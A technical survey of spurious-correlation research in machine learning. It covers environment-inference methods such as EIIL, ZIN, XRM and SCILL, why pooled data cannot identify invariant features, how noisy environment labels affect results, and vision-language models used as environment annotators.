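Overall, $X_1$ agrees with the class 75% of the time and $X_2$ 85% of the time. Two different processes, each with two environments of equal size, produce exactly this table:

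- **$X_1$ is invariant.** The process draws $X_1$ at random and sets $Y$ equal to it with probability 0.75. It then sets $X_2$ equal to $Y$ with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other.
- **$X_2$ is invariant.** The process draws $X_2$ at random and sets $Y$ equal to it with probability 0.85. It then sets $X_1$ equal to $Y$ with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.7 in the other.

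If $X_1$ is shape and $X_2$ is colour, the first process is Coloured MNIST. In the second, colour is the feature to keep and shape is the shortcut.

In both processes, the two features are independent given the class and agree with it at average rates of 0.75 and 0.85. Each cell therefore has the same probability in both processes, such as $0.75 \times 0.85 = 0.6375$ for the first. Collecting more data would not help, because the two distributions are identical. An algorithm that uses only the pooled data must treat both cases alike, so it cannot keep only shape in one and only colour in the other. Environment labels distinguish the two cases because they show which feature's agreement with the class changes.

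The general proof uses the fact that a joint distribution can be factored in any order:

$$P(X_v)\,P(Y \mid X_v)\,P(X_s \mid X_v, Y) \;=\; P(X_s)\,P(Y \mid X_s)\,P(X_v \mid X_s, Y).$$

The left-hand side describes a process in which the invariant feature $X_v$ comes first and determines the class, up to noise. Lin and colleagues use the right-hand side to construct a second process, which draws the spurious feature $X_s$ first, then the class given $X_s$, and finally $X_v$ given both. They define invariant features as the direct causes of the target, so $X_s$ is invariant in the new process, although the pooled data are the same. The proof does not divide the new process into environments, but the way $X_v$ is drawn could vary between environments as long as the variations average out.

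The theorem leaves room for environment inference to work. It implies that success depends on an assumption that the pooled data cannot test.

### Four versions of Coloured MNIST

Lin and colleagues turned the second process into an image dataset called MCOLOR. In its test images, shape agrees with the class only 10% of the time. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Method | Environment labels | Coloured MNIST | MCOLOR |
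|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| ERM on the invariant feature alone | No | 72.1 | 85.0 |

ERM's training accuracy was 86.4% on one dataset and 86.3% on the other, as expected from identical pooled data. EIIL's was also similar on both (72.5% and 74.0%). IRM's was 71.4% on the first dataset and 84.9% on the second, because the environment labels led it to use shape in the first and colour in the second.

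Pezeshki and colleagues ran a similar test of XRM and added two "inverse" versions, in which shape is the stronger predictor during training. The spurious feature again agrees with the class 10% of the time at test. The last three columns give test accuracy, and the final one is the accuracy a predictor would get using only the invariant feature.

| Version | Invariant feature | Shape agreement in training | Colour agreement in training | ERM | XRM with group DRO | Invariant feature only |
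|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | Shape | 0.75 | 0.80, 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| MCOLOR | Colour | 0.80, 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Inverse Coloured MNIST | Shape | 0.85 | 0.70, 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Inverse MCOLOR | Colour | 0.80, 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

Coloured MNIST and MCOLOR have the same pooled distribution, and so do the two inverse versions. XRM does better than ERM when shape is the invariant feature and worse when colour is, whichever is the stronger predictor. This fits XRM's design, which discards the feature its twin networks learn most easily, here colour.

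The methods rank as the theory predicts, but their exact scores are harder to explain. Suppose a predictor picks the class that shape and colour both suggest when they agree, and follows shape in a share $q$ of the remaining images. Its test accuracy is $0.10 + 0.65q$ on Coloured MNIST and $0.85 - 0.75q$ on MCOLOR, so the two scores add up to at most 0.95. Even a rule designed for these two test sets could not total more than 1.15. Lin and colleagues' scores add up to 0.95 for ERM and 0.85 for EIIL, but those of Pezeshki and colleagues add up to 1.22 for ERM and 1.28 for XRM. The two versions Pezeshki and colleagues used must therefore have differed in something besides the invariant feature, perhaps in how the settings were chosen. This makes the sizes of the gaps between methods less trustworthy.

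A person can sometimes supply the missing knowledge by looking at the inferred environments. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs without environment labels, XRM's twin networks correctly classified planes in blue skies and deer in green landscapes, but made mistakes on less typical pictures. This suggests that the networks use the background. A person needs to know about planes and deer to decide that the background should not matter.

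### Learning environments from time or place

ZIN adds an auxiliary variable $Z$, such as the date or location of each example. A small network $\rho$ takes $z_i$ and returns the probability $\rho_k(z_i)$ that example $i$ belongs to environment $k$, for a chosen number of environments $K$. The loss in environment $k$ is

$$R_k(\omega, \Phi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_k(z_i)\, \ell\big(f_\omega(\Phi(x_i)), y_i\big),$$

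where $\Phi$ extracts features and $f_\omega$ classifies them. The full objective is

$$\min_{\omega, \Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\, \omega_1, \dots, \omega_K}\ R(\omega, \Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[ R_k(\omega, \Phi) - R_k(\omega_k, \Phi) \big].$$

Each bracket measures how much the loss in environment $k$ would fall if that environment had its own classifier $\omega_k$. Training adjusts $\rho$ to increase these differences and adjusts the features to reduce them.

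EIIL also looks for the division with the largest penalty, but it gives each example its own adjustable probability. ZIN brings in the outside information by requiring two examples with the same date to receive the same probabilities, whatever their classes. Lin and colleagues criticize EIIL because its two stages cannot be optimized jointly, but their own implementation also has two stages. It first learns $\rho$ alongside an ERM model, then fixes $\rho$ and trains with a gradient penalty like IRMv1's.

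The method works only if $Z$ meets two conditions. Write $H(Y \mid \cdot)$ for the uncertainty that remains about the class. The first condition is that for every possible $\rho$,

$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v).$$

The second is that for each spurious feature $X_s^k$, there is some $\rho$ and some $C > 0$ with

$$H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \geq C.$$

These conditions resemble the requirements for a useful environment variable but are stricter. The invariant feature must be stable under every division that $Z$ allows, because the search could find any of them, and each spurious feature must be unstable under at least one division.

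If the first condition fails, $\rho$ can divide the data so that the invariant feature appears unstable, and training discards information it should keep. This happens when $Z$ directly causes the target or is caused by it. If the second fails, some spurious feature looks stable under every division, and the model keeps it because it improves prediction. For models that select among separately observed features, Lin and colleagues prove that the conditions are necessary and sufficient under further assumptions. They extend the guarantee to linear mixtures of features but not to deep networks in general.

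A simulation shows both failures. The invariant feature predicts the right class 80% of the time everywhere. The reliability of the spurious feature varies with one map coordinate, $r_2$, but not the other, $r_1$. The table gives accuracy (%) in the worst of four test environments.

| Information given to $\rho$ | Condition that fails | Worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | None | 77.3 |
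| $r_2$ only | None | 77.2 |
| $r_1$ only | Second | 16.8 |
| The input features | First | 26.0 |
| The input features and the class | First | 58.9 |

ERM, which uses no environments, scored 16.6%, and using the uninformative coordinate did no better. Using the input features alone, as clustering does, helped only a little. Adding the class gave almost the same accuracy as EIIL, which scored 58.7%. This is expected, since EIIL's individual probabilities can also encode the class. EIIL beat ERM by 42 points here, so a method that violates the first condition can still be useful.

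### ZIN's results

In another simulation, the spurious feature predicted the right class 99.9% of the time in an early period and 70% in a later one, while the invariant feature did so 90% of the time in both. Worst-case accuracy was 57.3% for ERM, 16.8% for EIIL and 85.4% for ZIN, which used only the time of each example. IRM with the true periods reached 85.5%. EIIL probably failed because its reference model had learned the invariant feature, which was the better predictor overall.

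True environment labels did not always give the best results. Lin and colleagues divided a map into four blocks that formed two pairs, with the same spurious relation within each pair. In the worst test environment, IRM with the four correct blocks scored 82.2%, while ZIN, which merged each pair into one environment, scored 87.2%. Lin and colleagues suspect the finer partition was less effective because its environments overlapped so heavily.

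The next table covers three real datasets.

| Task and measure | Variable used by ZIN | ERM | EIIL | ZIN | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, worst error (lower is better) | Year built | 0.670 | 1.391 | 0.482 | 0.682 |
| Smiling in CelebA, worst accuracy | Seven other attributes | 47.6% | 50.5% | 67.3% | 75.0% |
| Land cover in Africa, accuracy | Location | 58.3% | 64.8% | 66.1% | – |

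The house-price models trained on houses built up to 1950 and predicted the prices of newer ones. ZIN and IRM both used the year of construction, but IRM used it as five ten-year segments chosen by hand. ZIN's advantage therefore came from how it used the year, though these results have no error bars. Giving EIIL the year as an ordinary input did not help.

In CelebA, gender was the shortcut, and only IRM and group DRO received gender labels. ZIN scored no better than ERM with one attribute and reached 63.5% with four. With seven loosely related attributes, such as "young", "blond hair" and "eyeglasses", it achieved about 70% of IRM's gain over ERM and beat group DRO, which scored 58.1%. One of the seven, high cheekbones, is questionable because smiling, the target, raises the cheeks. The attribute would then be partly an effect of the target, which the first condition rules out.

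In the land-cover experiment, Lin and colleagues tested a variable that violates the first condition. They replaced location with climate, which directly helps to predict vegetation type, and ZIN's accuracy fell to 62.5%. EIIL, which uses no auxiliary variable, was more accurate.

### The value of a rough label

Environment labels can contain many errors and still provide information that pooled data lack. If 30% of the environment labels in Coloured MNIST and MCOLOR are wrong at random, colour agreement in Coloured MNIST is 0.87 in one labelled environment and 0.83 in the other, while shape agreement is 0.75 in both. In MCOLOR, shape agreement is 0.77 and 0.73, while colour agreement is 0.85 in both. With 25,000 images per environment, chance would typically produce differences of only about 0.004, so these labels are enough to identify the invariant feature in both datasets.

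EIIL's ideal split creates a much larger contrast, with colour agreement of 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. But a reference model that has learned colour produces this split in both datasets, and in MCOLOR the split leads IRM to discard the right feature. A more refined search would only find the same split more reliably. The rough labels are more useful because they contain information about how the data arose, although a gap of only 0.04 may be hard to exploit with a penalty.

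Someone still has to judge whether the grouping variable is suitable. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that checking whether an environment preserves the invariant relation requires knowing the invariant feature, which the method is meant to find. Knowing how the data were collected can help. For example, a researcher may have good reason to think that the date of a photograph does not affect which animal is in it, even without knowing which pixels a network should use.

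### When groups are sufficient

A reference model known to rely on shortcuts may also provide outside knowledge. In *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) ask whether groups built from such a model are enough to remove the shortcuts. They assume that the invariant and spurious features are independent given the class, and derive two criteria that the groups must meet to do this.

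**Falsity exposure** concerns any quantity $h(S)$ computed from the spurious features $S$. If its relation to the class is the same in every group, it must have no relation to the class at all:

$$P(Y \mid h(S), g) = P(Y \mid h(S), g') \ \text{ for all } g, g' \quad \Rightarrow \quad P(Y \mid h(S)) = P(Y).$$

Otherwise, a predictor could use $h(S)$ without incurring a penalty.

**Label balance** requires the same class proportions in every group. Otherwise, the penalty can also act against the invariant feature. This could happen if the mix of gases changed between the Gas Sensor batches. EDNIL penalises mutual information between environment and class for the same reason.

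EIIL's split of Coloured MNIST meets both criteria, but the first can fail when the images contain a second shortcut. Suppose colour agrees with the class 90% of the time and a small patch in the image 80% of the time, independently given the class. A model that uses both follows colour when they disagree, so its errors are the images with misleading colours. The patch agrees with the class 80% of the time among both the errors and the correct predictions, so the split gives IRM no basis for discarding the patch. The second criterion can fail on real data. EIIL split MultiNLI into two groups in which the ratios of one class to the other were 2.87 and 0.17.

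Chen and colleagues propose a method called SCILL that addresses each criterion in turn. It sorts examples by the reference model's output and keeps dividing them at the median until a statistical test finds little relation between output and class within each group. It then gives an example of class $y$ in group $g$ the weight

$$w_g(y) = \frac{P(Y=y)}{P(Y=y \mid g)},$$

which equalizes the class proportions across groups.

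The weights can make an otherwise useless label useful. Grouping Waterbirds by background gave IRM nothing to compare. After reweighting, waterbirds make up 23% of both groups, and each of the 56 waterbirds on land counts as about 15 birds. The background no longer predicts the class, so a model gains nothing by using it.

To test the method, Chen and colleagues added colour and patch shortcuts to MNIST. A model that didn't use the shortcuts could score at most 75%. The table gives test accuracy (%) with the IRM penalty for settings chosen on data resembling the training set and for settings chosen on data resembling the test set.

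| Method | Training-like data | Test-like data |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.6 | 54.5 |
| EIIL | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| SCILL | 62.5 | 67.5 |
| SCILL without reweighting | 51.0 | 53.5 |

EIIL's groups had nearly equal class proportions in this experiment, so EIIL probably failed because its groups did not expose the shortcut. A perfect split into majority and minority images did no better, at 63.9% with test-like data.

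HANS is a test set for models trained on MultiNLI, with examples in which word overlap is misleading. ERM scored 64.9% on it, EIIL 65.4% and SCILL 69.1%, with standard deviations of one to three points. Balancing EIIL's groups without changing how it formed them gave 63.9%, and SCILL without reweighting scored 64.3%. SCILL's way of forming groups and its reweighting therefore both seem necessary.

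The impossibility result still applies to SCILL. SCILL's guarantee requires a reference model that uses only spurious features, and on MCOLOR a reference model that had learned colour would lead SCILL to remove colour.

### The same limit on graphs

Some data are graphs. In a molecule, for example, the atoms are nodes and the bonds are edges. The invariant feature may be a subgraph, such as a functional group that determines a chemical property, while the rest of the molecule is spurious. Environment labels for graphs can be expensive, so several methods generate new environments or infer the existing ones.

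*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) shows how both approaches can fail. Its simplest graphs join one invariant piece to one spurious piece. Suppose the invariant piece agrees with the class 80% of the time in both environments, and the spurious piece 90% of the time in one and 70% in the other. If the environments are pooled in equal amounts, both pieces agree with the class 80% of the time, and the pooled data would be the same if their roles were swapped.

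Generating environments can make the problem worse. Some methods do this by joining the supposedly invariant part of one graph to the supposedly spurious part of another and giving the new graph the first graph's class. If the model has confused the two parts, the new graphs preserve the spurious part's correlation with the class and randomize the invariant part. In one example, the invariant part's agreement with the class falls from 75% to 50%, while the spurious part's stays at 85%.

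Chen, Bian and colleagues propose two assumptions meant to make the problem solvable without auxiliary variables. "Variation sufficiency" requires each spurious subgraph's relation to the class to differ between at least two training environments. "Variation consistency" requires that in every environment, the invariant and spurious parts differ in how strongly they predict the class. They say the second assumption resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample.

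The assumption excludes the case in which both pieces agree 80% of the time, but not the original counterexample. Colour is the stronger predictor in both environments of Coloured MNIST and of MCOLOR, so both datasets satisfy the assumption, yet their pooled distributions are still identical. Any method that succeeds on both must use further information.

Their own method, GALA, trains an assistant model with ERM and separates the graphs it classifies correctly from those it misclassifies. It then looks for a subgraph that graphs of the same class share across the two sets. The theory also assumes that the size of the invariant subgraph is known, which could be one source of further information. The table shows test accuracy (%) on four simulated datasets.

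| Invariant agreement | Spurious agreement | ERM | GALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 77.3 | 84.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 75.7 | 83.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 51.4 | 76.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 42.7 | 72.5 |

GALA did well whichever piece was the stronger predictor. But no two of these datasets have the same predictive strengths with the two pieces' roles reversed, so the experiment does not test the case the theorem rules out. On a graph version of Coloured MNIST, GALA raised accuracy from 21.6% to 68.9%. On six drug-discovery datasets, it beat ERM by 0.8 to 3.8 points.

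In *Joint Learning of Label and Environment Causal Independence for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Gui, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead use supplied environment labels. They argue that simple groupings or deterministic algorithms can provide many such labels for graphs, and that these labels can help even if they are not very accurate.

Their method, LECI, selects a subgraph and trains two discriminators. One predicts the environment from the selected part and the other predicts the class from the remainder, while the selector learns to make both fail. This should remove spurious structure from the selected part without leaving useful structure in the remainder. LECI assumes that the invariant subgraph is independent of the environment, which would not hold for Waterbirds grouped by background.

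On a synthetic task with unfamiliar base graphs at test, LECI scored 84.6%, compared with 60.9% for ERM. IRM and domain-adversarial training used the same environment labels as LECI but scored only 64.9% and 50.6%, so access to the labels was not enough. LECI also needed both of its discriminators, since it scored 62.1% or 64.0% with only one. Gui and colleagues found smaller gains on real data. On an HIV dataset whose test molecules had unfamiliar core structures, LECI scored 74.4% and ERM 70.4%. Because the labels did not vary between methods, the comparison does not show how accurate they had to be.

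### Changing the penalty

Later work has also revised the IRM penalty itself. Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, build on a 2024 result that interprets it as a form of total variation, a measure of how much a function changes over its domain. Here the function is the risk $R$, and it changes with the classifier $w$. Replacing squared gradients with absolute ones gives the objective

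$$\min_\Phi\ \mathbb{E}_w[R(w \circ \Phi)] + \lambda_\Phi \big(\mathbb{E}_w[\,|\nabla_w R(w \circ \Phi)|\,]\big)^2.$$

The earlier work found that a fixed penalty weight is generally not enough for out-of-distribution generalization, and that the weight $\lambda_\Phi$ should depend on the features. Wang and colleagues learn this weight with a second set of parameters, which are trained to increase the weighted penalty while the main model is trained to reduce the total loss. Because the penalty is never negative, a larger weight never lowers the total loss, and the limits on those parameters determine how large the weight can become. They report that their method outperforms the fixed-weight version in most situations.

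Learning the penalty weight could remove some of the tuning that IRM needs. But the training environments must still be diverse, and the version for data without environment labels uses an auxiliary variable, as ZIN does. A larger weight also cannot help when Coloured MNIST is divided at random, because the penalty on colour is then close to zero.

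## Random label errors and labels written by vision-language models

Random errors in environment labels make the labelled environments more alike, which weakens any method that compares them. How quickly the benefit disappears depends on the data as well as the share of wrong labels. In Coloured MNIST the benefit shrinks gradually, but in Waterbirds, with 10% of labels wrong, most of the images assigned to the smallest group belong to other groups.

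### Random flips in Coloured MNIST

Suppose the two training environments are the same size and a share $h$ of the environment labels flip at random. Each labelled environment then contains a share $h$ of images from the other one, so colour agreement becomes

$$0.9(1-h) + 0.8h \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8(1-h) + 0.9h.$$

The gap shrinks from 0.1 to $0.1(1-2h)$. Shape still agrees with the class 75% of the time in both environments, so random flips do not make the invariant feature look unstable. IRMv1 squares its gradients, so the penalty on colour shrinks faster than the gap, by a factor of $(1-2h)^2$. The table's last column gives the value of $\lambda$ above which the shape predictor has a lower objective than the colour predictor.

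| Labels flipped | Colour agreement | Gap | Penalty on colour | $\lambda$ needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 and 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.0150 | 19 |
| 10% | 0.89 and 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.0096 | 29 |
| 20% | 0.88 and 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.0054 | 52 |
| 30% | 0.87 and 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.0024 | 116 |
| 40% | 0.86 and 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.0006 | 464 |
| 50% | 0.85 and 0.85 | 0 | 0 | none |

With unlimited data, a larger $\lambda$ could make up for any error rate below 50%.

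The error rate alone predicts the loss poorly. EIIL's ideal split matches the original labels on only 55% of the images, yet its penalty on colour is 2.24. Random labels with the same 55% match would leave a gap of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.00015, about 15,000 times smaller.

A larger $\lambda$ also magnifies differences that arise by chance. Coloured MNIST has 50,000 training images, enough to detect a gap of 0.02. With 1,360 images, the size of one training set in the experiment described below, chance alone would give the shape predictor an average penalty of about 0.0007. That is as large as the systematic penalty on colour at 40% noise. Even with correct labels, Arjovsky and colleagues found that their IRM model was not perfectly invariant at the extremes of its output. They suspected that too few images fell there to estimate such small differences between environments.

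Random errors in environment labels may also make IRMv1 perform worse than ERM, as well as weakening its penalty. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) studies an abstract version of Coloured MNIST in which shape disagrees with the class 10% of the time, and colour disagrees 20% of the time in one environment and 25% in the other. IRMv1 finds a worse predictor than ERM there, although every environment label is correct. Random errors can produce the same two environments. If colour really disagreed with the class 15% and 30% of the time, giving a random third of the images the wrong environment label would change those rates to 20% and 25%.

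### Random flips in Waterbirds

If 10% of the background labels in Waterbirds flip, about 50 of the 56 waterbirds on land keep their label, but about 106 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water join them. Two thirds of the group is then wrong. More generally, if a share $m$ of a class appears on the unusual background, random flips leave that group with

$$\frac{\text{genuine members}}{\text{false members}} = \frac{m}{1-m}\cdot\frac{1-h}{h}.$$

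The two are equal when $h = m$, which is 5% for both classes in Waterbirds.

Many methods use the groups to rebalance the data. When the labels are correct, giving the four groups equal weight makes the background agree with the class in exactly half of the weighted data, so the background no longer predicts the class. The last column below gives the agreement when the weights are based on flipped labels.

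| Labels flipped | Genuine waterbirds on land | Added from water | Genuine share | Background agreement after rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 5% | 53 | 53 | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 50 | 106 | 32% | 84% |
| 20% | 45 | 211 | 17% | 91% |
| 30% | 39 | 317 | 11% | 93% |
| 50% | 28 | 529 | 5% | 95% |

Without any rebalancing, the agreement is 95%. Flipping 10% of the labels therefore undoes about three quarters of the correction, and flipping 20% undoes most of the rest. In Coloured MNIST, by comparison, 10% noise removes about a third of the penalty.

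Group DRO chooses its weights during training, but it faces the same problem. For a predictor that looks only at the background, 10% noise in the background labels lowers the average loss on the labelled group "waterbirds on land" from above 4 to about 1.45. Group DRO would still emphasize this group, because its loss remains the highest. But two thirds of the emphasized images would show waterbirds on water, where the background gives the right answer. Errors in class labels instead raise a group's loss. In *Focus on the Common Good* (2021), group DRO trained only on the one group in which some class labels had been deliberately flipped.

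The same error rate does much less harm to the Waterbirds validation set. Half of each class appears on each background there, so $m$ is 50% and 10% noise leaves every group 90% correct. An imperfect annotator's labels would therefore do less harm if used for tuning, or for refitting the last layer on validation data, than if used to rebalance the training set.

### The effect on trained models

Feng and colleagues measured how much accuracy five methods lose when environment labels are wrong. They used Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) and NICO++, which has photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light. They used three splits of NICO++, each with four contexts for training and the other two for testing.

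Only the training environment labels changed between conditions. Feng and colleagues tuned each method on validation scores that do not require environment labels. For every method, they trained a small network on fixed features from a pretrained model that divides an image into seven regions and represents each region with 256 numbers.

The five methods were IRM, group DRO, CORAL, DFR and SCER. SCER uses the average features of each class and environment to estimate which directions in feature space are spurious, and penalizes the classifier for relying on them. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) for all but CORAL, averaged over three seeds and the four datasets, with the three NICO++ splits counted as one dataset. Ordinary training, which uses no environment labels, scored 47.77%.

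| Environment labels | IRM | Group DRO | SCER | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 61.27 | 55.66 | 49.39 | 62.50 |
| 10% noise | 54.29 | 53.70 | 48.27 | 54.55 |
| 20% noise | 50.13 | 50.85 | 46.44 | 51.67 |
| 30% noise | 46.17 | 48.11 | 44.57 | 50.59 |
| 40% noise | 44.45 | 43.54 | 47.40 | 50.60 |
| 50% noise | 42.70 | 44.14 | 45.77 | 50.45 |

With oracle labels, IRM was 13.5 points ahead of ordinary training. Its lead fell to 6.5 points at 10% noise and 2.4 points at 20%, and at 30% it was slightly behind. The standard deviations over seeds were about 3 points for ordinary training and for IRM at 20% noise, so IRM may have lost its lead at a somewhat lower or higher noise level than the averages suggest.

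DFR also lost more than half of its lead at 10% noise, but then levelled off at about 50.5%, still above ordinary training. Its remaining lead may come from refitting the last layer on held-out images with balanced classes, which helps even when the environment labels are useless. Group DRO lost only two points at 10% noise and was level with ordinary training at 30%. Its standard deviation at 10% noise was 4.3 points, so the small loss there could be due to chance variation between random seeds. SCER's lead was less than two points even without noise.

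CORAL scored 42.10% at 10% noise and 38.31% at 50%, always below ordinary training. Wrong environment labels are probably not the only reason, because ordinary training gave the classes equal weight in this experiment while CORAL did not, and CORAL did especially badly on CelebA, where blond hair is the rarer class.

Noise reduced average-group accuracy, which counts every test group equally, much less than worst-group accuracy. Someone who monitored only the average could therefore easily overlook the damage. Between oracle labels and 50% noise, IRM's average fell by 4.6 points (from 75.29% to 70.65%), while its worst-group accuracy fell by 18.6 points. For group DRO, the average fell by 3.2 points and worst-group accuracy by 11.5.

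The early losses of IRM and DFR resemble the Waterbirds calculation more than the Coloured MNIST one. But Feng and colleagues publish the noise results only as averages over the four datasets, so readers cannot check whether Waterbirds itself follows the predicted curve.

They also do not say how they chose the noisy labels. If they changed each selected label to a different one, then at 50% noise the labels in the three datasets with two environments would carry no information. If they redrew each selected label from all the categories, half of the redrawn labels in those datasets would be right by chance, so "50% noise" would mean 25% errors and the true slope would be twice as steep. On NICO++, which has four training environments, the labels would still carry information under either method.

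### Labels from vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text, so it can annotate a dataset that has no environment labels. Feng and colleagues tested five small open models for this. Each model received the whole image, a description of the task and a list of allowed environments, and had to choose one environment from the list.

The instructions were meant to keep the class from influencing the models' answers. For Waterbirds, the models had to identify whether the background was land or water, "not the bird type". For CelebA, they had to describe the person's apparent gender presentation without using hair colour, which was the target. For NICO++, the prompt defined each context in a few words, for example "dim" as dim lighting, and the models had to choose the best match.

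The table gives worst-group accuracy (%), averaged as before, for the three methods with the most contrasting results.

| Source of labels | IRM | CORAL | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 57.64 | 46.53 | 58.73 |
| Ministral 3 | 55.85 | 46.65 | 58.58 |
| Gemma 4 | 56.88 | 48.80 | 58.19 |
| InternVL3.5 | 59.38 | 47.03 | 57.62 |
| MiniCPM-V4.5 | 59.29 | 46.19 | 61.27 |
| Oracle with 10% noise | 54.29 | 42.10 | 54.55 |

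All fifteen scores are higher than the corresponding scores with 10% noise. IRM kept 60% to 86% of the lead it had with oracle labels. Group DRO scored higher with MiniCPM-V4.5's labels (58.16%) than with oracle labels (55.66%), and lower with Qwen3-VL's (53.39%), but the standard deviations were close to 3 points. SCER stayed within about two points of its oracle score with labels from Qwen3-VL, Ministral 3, Gemma 4 and InternVL3.5.

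Feng and colleagues did not measure how often the models' environment labels match the oracle labels. The rate of random noise that would lower accuracy as much as the models' labels do gives a rough estimate of how often they differ. Linear interpolation between the oracle result and the result at 10% noise puts this rate at 3% to 8% for IRM and 2% to 6% for DFR. The rates would be lower if accuracy falls fastest when noise is first added, as the Waterbirds calculation suggests.

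The simplest explanation is that the models made few mistakes, since most photographs are easy to classify as land or water, or as indoors or outdoors. Or they may have made more mistakes, but on images where a mistake does little harm. When a bird hides most of a lake, an annotator may well write "land", but a classifier can't use much of the lake either. Moving that image to another group therefore changes the training signal less than moving one with an obvious lake. Some disagreements might even correct the dataset, if the supplied label describes the original scenery and the model describes what is still visible after the bird was pasted on. Comparing the two sets of labels image by image would show how much each explanation contributes.

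Systematic errors can also do more harm than random ones. Suppose a model guessed the background from the bird, writing "water" for every waterbird and "land" for every landbird. It would mislabel only the 240 birds on the opposite background, an error rate of 5%, but its labels would produce the useless split by class and leave both minority groups empty. With random errors at the same rate, half the examples labelled as each minority group would really belong to it. Qwen3-VL evidently mostly avoided this mistake, since IRM reached 60.5% on the worst group of Waterbirds with its labels, compared with 37.1% for ordinary training.

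A model's skill at a related task may be a poor guide to how useful its environment labels are. Of the five models, MiniCPM-V4.5 wrote the environment labels that gave the best DFR result. But it was clearly the worst when Feng and colleagues had each model rank the regions of an image by their relevance to the task, which is the basis of their own method. The final worst-group accuracy was 56.0% with MiniCPM-V4.5, compared with 63.3% to 65.3% with the others.

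### Finding the categories

In all of these runs, a person supplied the list of environments. The vision-language model saved the work of labelling each image, but someone had to know already that the background mattered for Waterbirds and gender for CelebA. DRO-B2T, which Feng and colleagues adapted from earlier work, tries to find the categories from a classifier's mistakes. For MetaShift and NICO++, they applied it as follows:

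1. Train an ordinary classifier on 80% of the training set and test it on the other 20%.
2. Have Qwen3-VL write captions for samples of the images it classified correctly and of those it misclassified.
3. Extract keywords from the captions, and keep the five most typical of the errors and the five most typical of the correct predictions.
4. Use CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to assign every training image to the closer of the two keyword sets.
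5. Combine this assignment with the class to form groups for group DRO.

The keyword sets used for Waterbirds and CelebA had already been published. Like EIIL and XRM, the procedure assumes that errors reveal the shortcut, but it groups images by their content rather than by the errors. A mislabelled landbird on land would therefore be grouped with the other birds on land. A person can also inspect the keywords before training.

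Group DRO's worst-group accuracy averaged 58.2% with these inferred groups, 53.4% with Qwen3-VL's direct labels and 55.7% with oracle labels. The standard deviations were again about 3 points, and the range of settings differed slightly, so the inferred groups may be no better than the direct labels, though they do not appear to be worse.

A model that can label the background can usually classify the bird as well. When asked directly for the class, Qwen3-VL scored 63.7% on the worst group, averaged over the four datasets, which is higher than any of the five methods achieved even with oracle labels. The reason to use it as an annotator instead is that a small network can then classify images faster. Qwen3-VL took 135 milliseconds per image to classify directly, whereas the small network trained with ordinary cross-entropy took about 2 milliseconds, including the time to compute its features.

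### How the results depend on the set-up

Environment labels affected IRM in two ways in this experiment. On Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift, Feng and colleagues balanced IRM's training batches to contain equal numbers of images from every combination of class and environment. With correct labels, this balancing alone makes the background useless for predicting the class on Waterbirds, where the IRM penalty has nothing to compare.

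IRM's gain on Waterbirds therefore probably comes mostly from the sampling, and its steep decline under noise may be largely due to the failure of rebalancing described above. The experiment does not include a run with balanced sampling and no penalty, so it cannot separate the effect of the sampling from that of the penalty or show how the penalty alone responds to noise.

The average over datasets also hides large differences between them. The next table gives worst-group accuracy (%) with Qwen3-VL's labels.

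| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 37.1 | 51.7 | 43.5 | 58.8 |
| IRM | 60.5 | 55.9 | 56.7 | 57.5 |
| Group DRO | 54.0 | 56.3 | 45.1 | 58.1 |
| CORAL | 60.4 | 27.6 | 40.5 | 57.6 |
| SCER | 33.5 | 51.5 | 45.6 | 58.9 |
| DFR | 46.3 | 84.1 | 52.6 | 52.1 |

More than half of IRM's average gain came from Waterbirds, and about three quarters of DFR's came from CelebA. On NICO++, IRM did slightly worse than ordinary training on all three splits, so it had no gain there to lose. If NICO++ therefore contributed little to IRM's average decline of 18.6 points, IRM must have lost about 25 points on average across the other three datasets.

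DFR's result on Waterbirds is weak because this version refits the last layer on a fifth of the training set, and that fifth contains only about 11 waterbirds on land. With 10% noise, the group labelled as waterbirds on land would contain about 10 of these and 21 waterbirds on water. Earlier work that refitted the layer on validation data reached 92.9%.

Group DRO's 54.0% on Waterbirds is far below the 84.6% to 90.5% that Sagawa and colleagues obtained by training the whole network with correct labels and strong regularization. Feng and colleagues used neither a weight penalty nor the group-size adjustment in their main experiments. When they raised the weight penalty from 0 to 0.1, group DRO's average worst-group accuracy rose from 53.4% to 58.2% at the usual learning rate but fell from 58.3% to 49.3% at a rate ten times higher. IRM's accuracy at the higher rate rose from 51.1% to 60.5%.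 These effects are as large as those of 10% or 20% noise, so different settings could change the slopes considerably.

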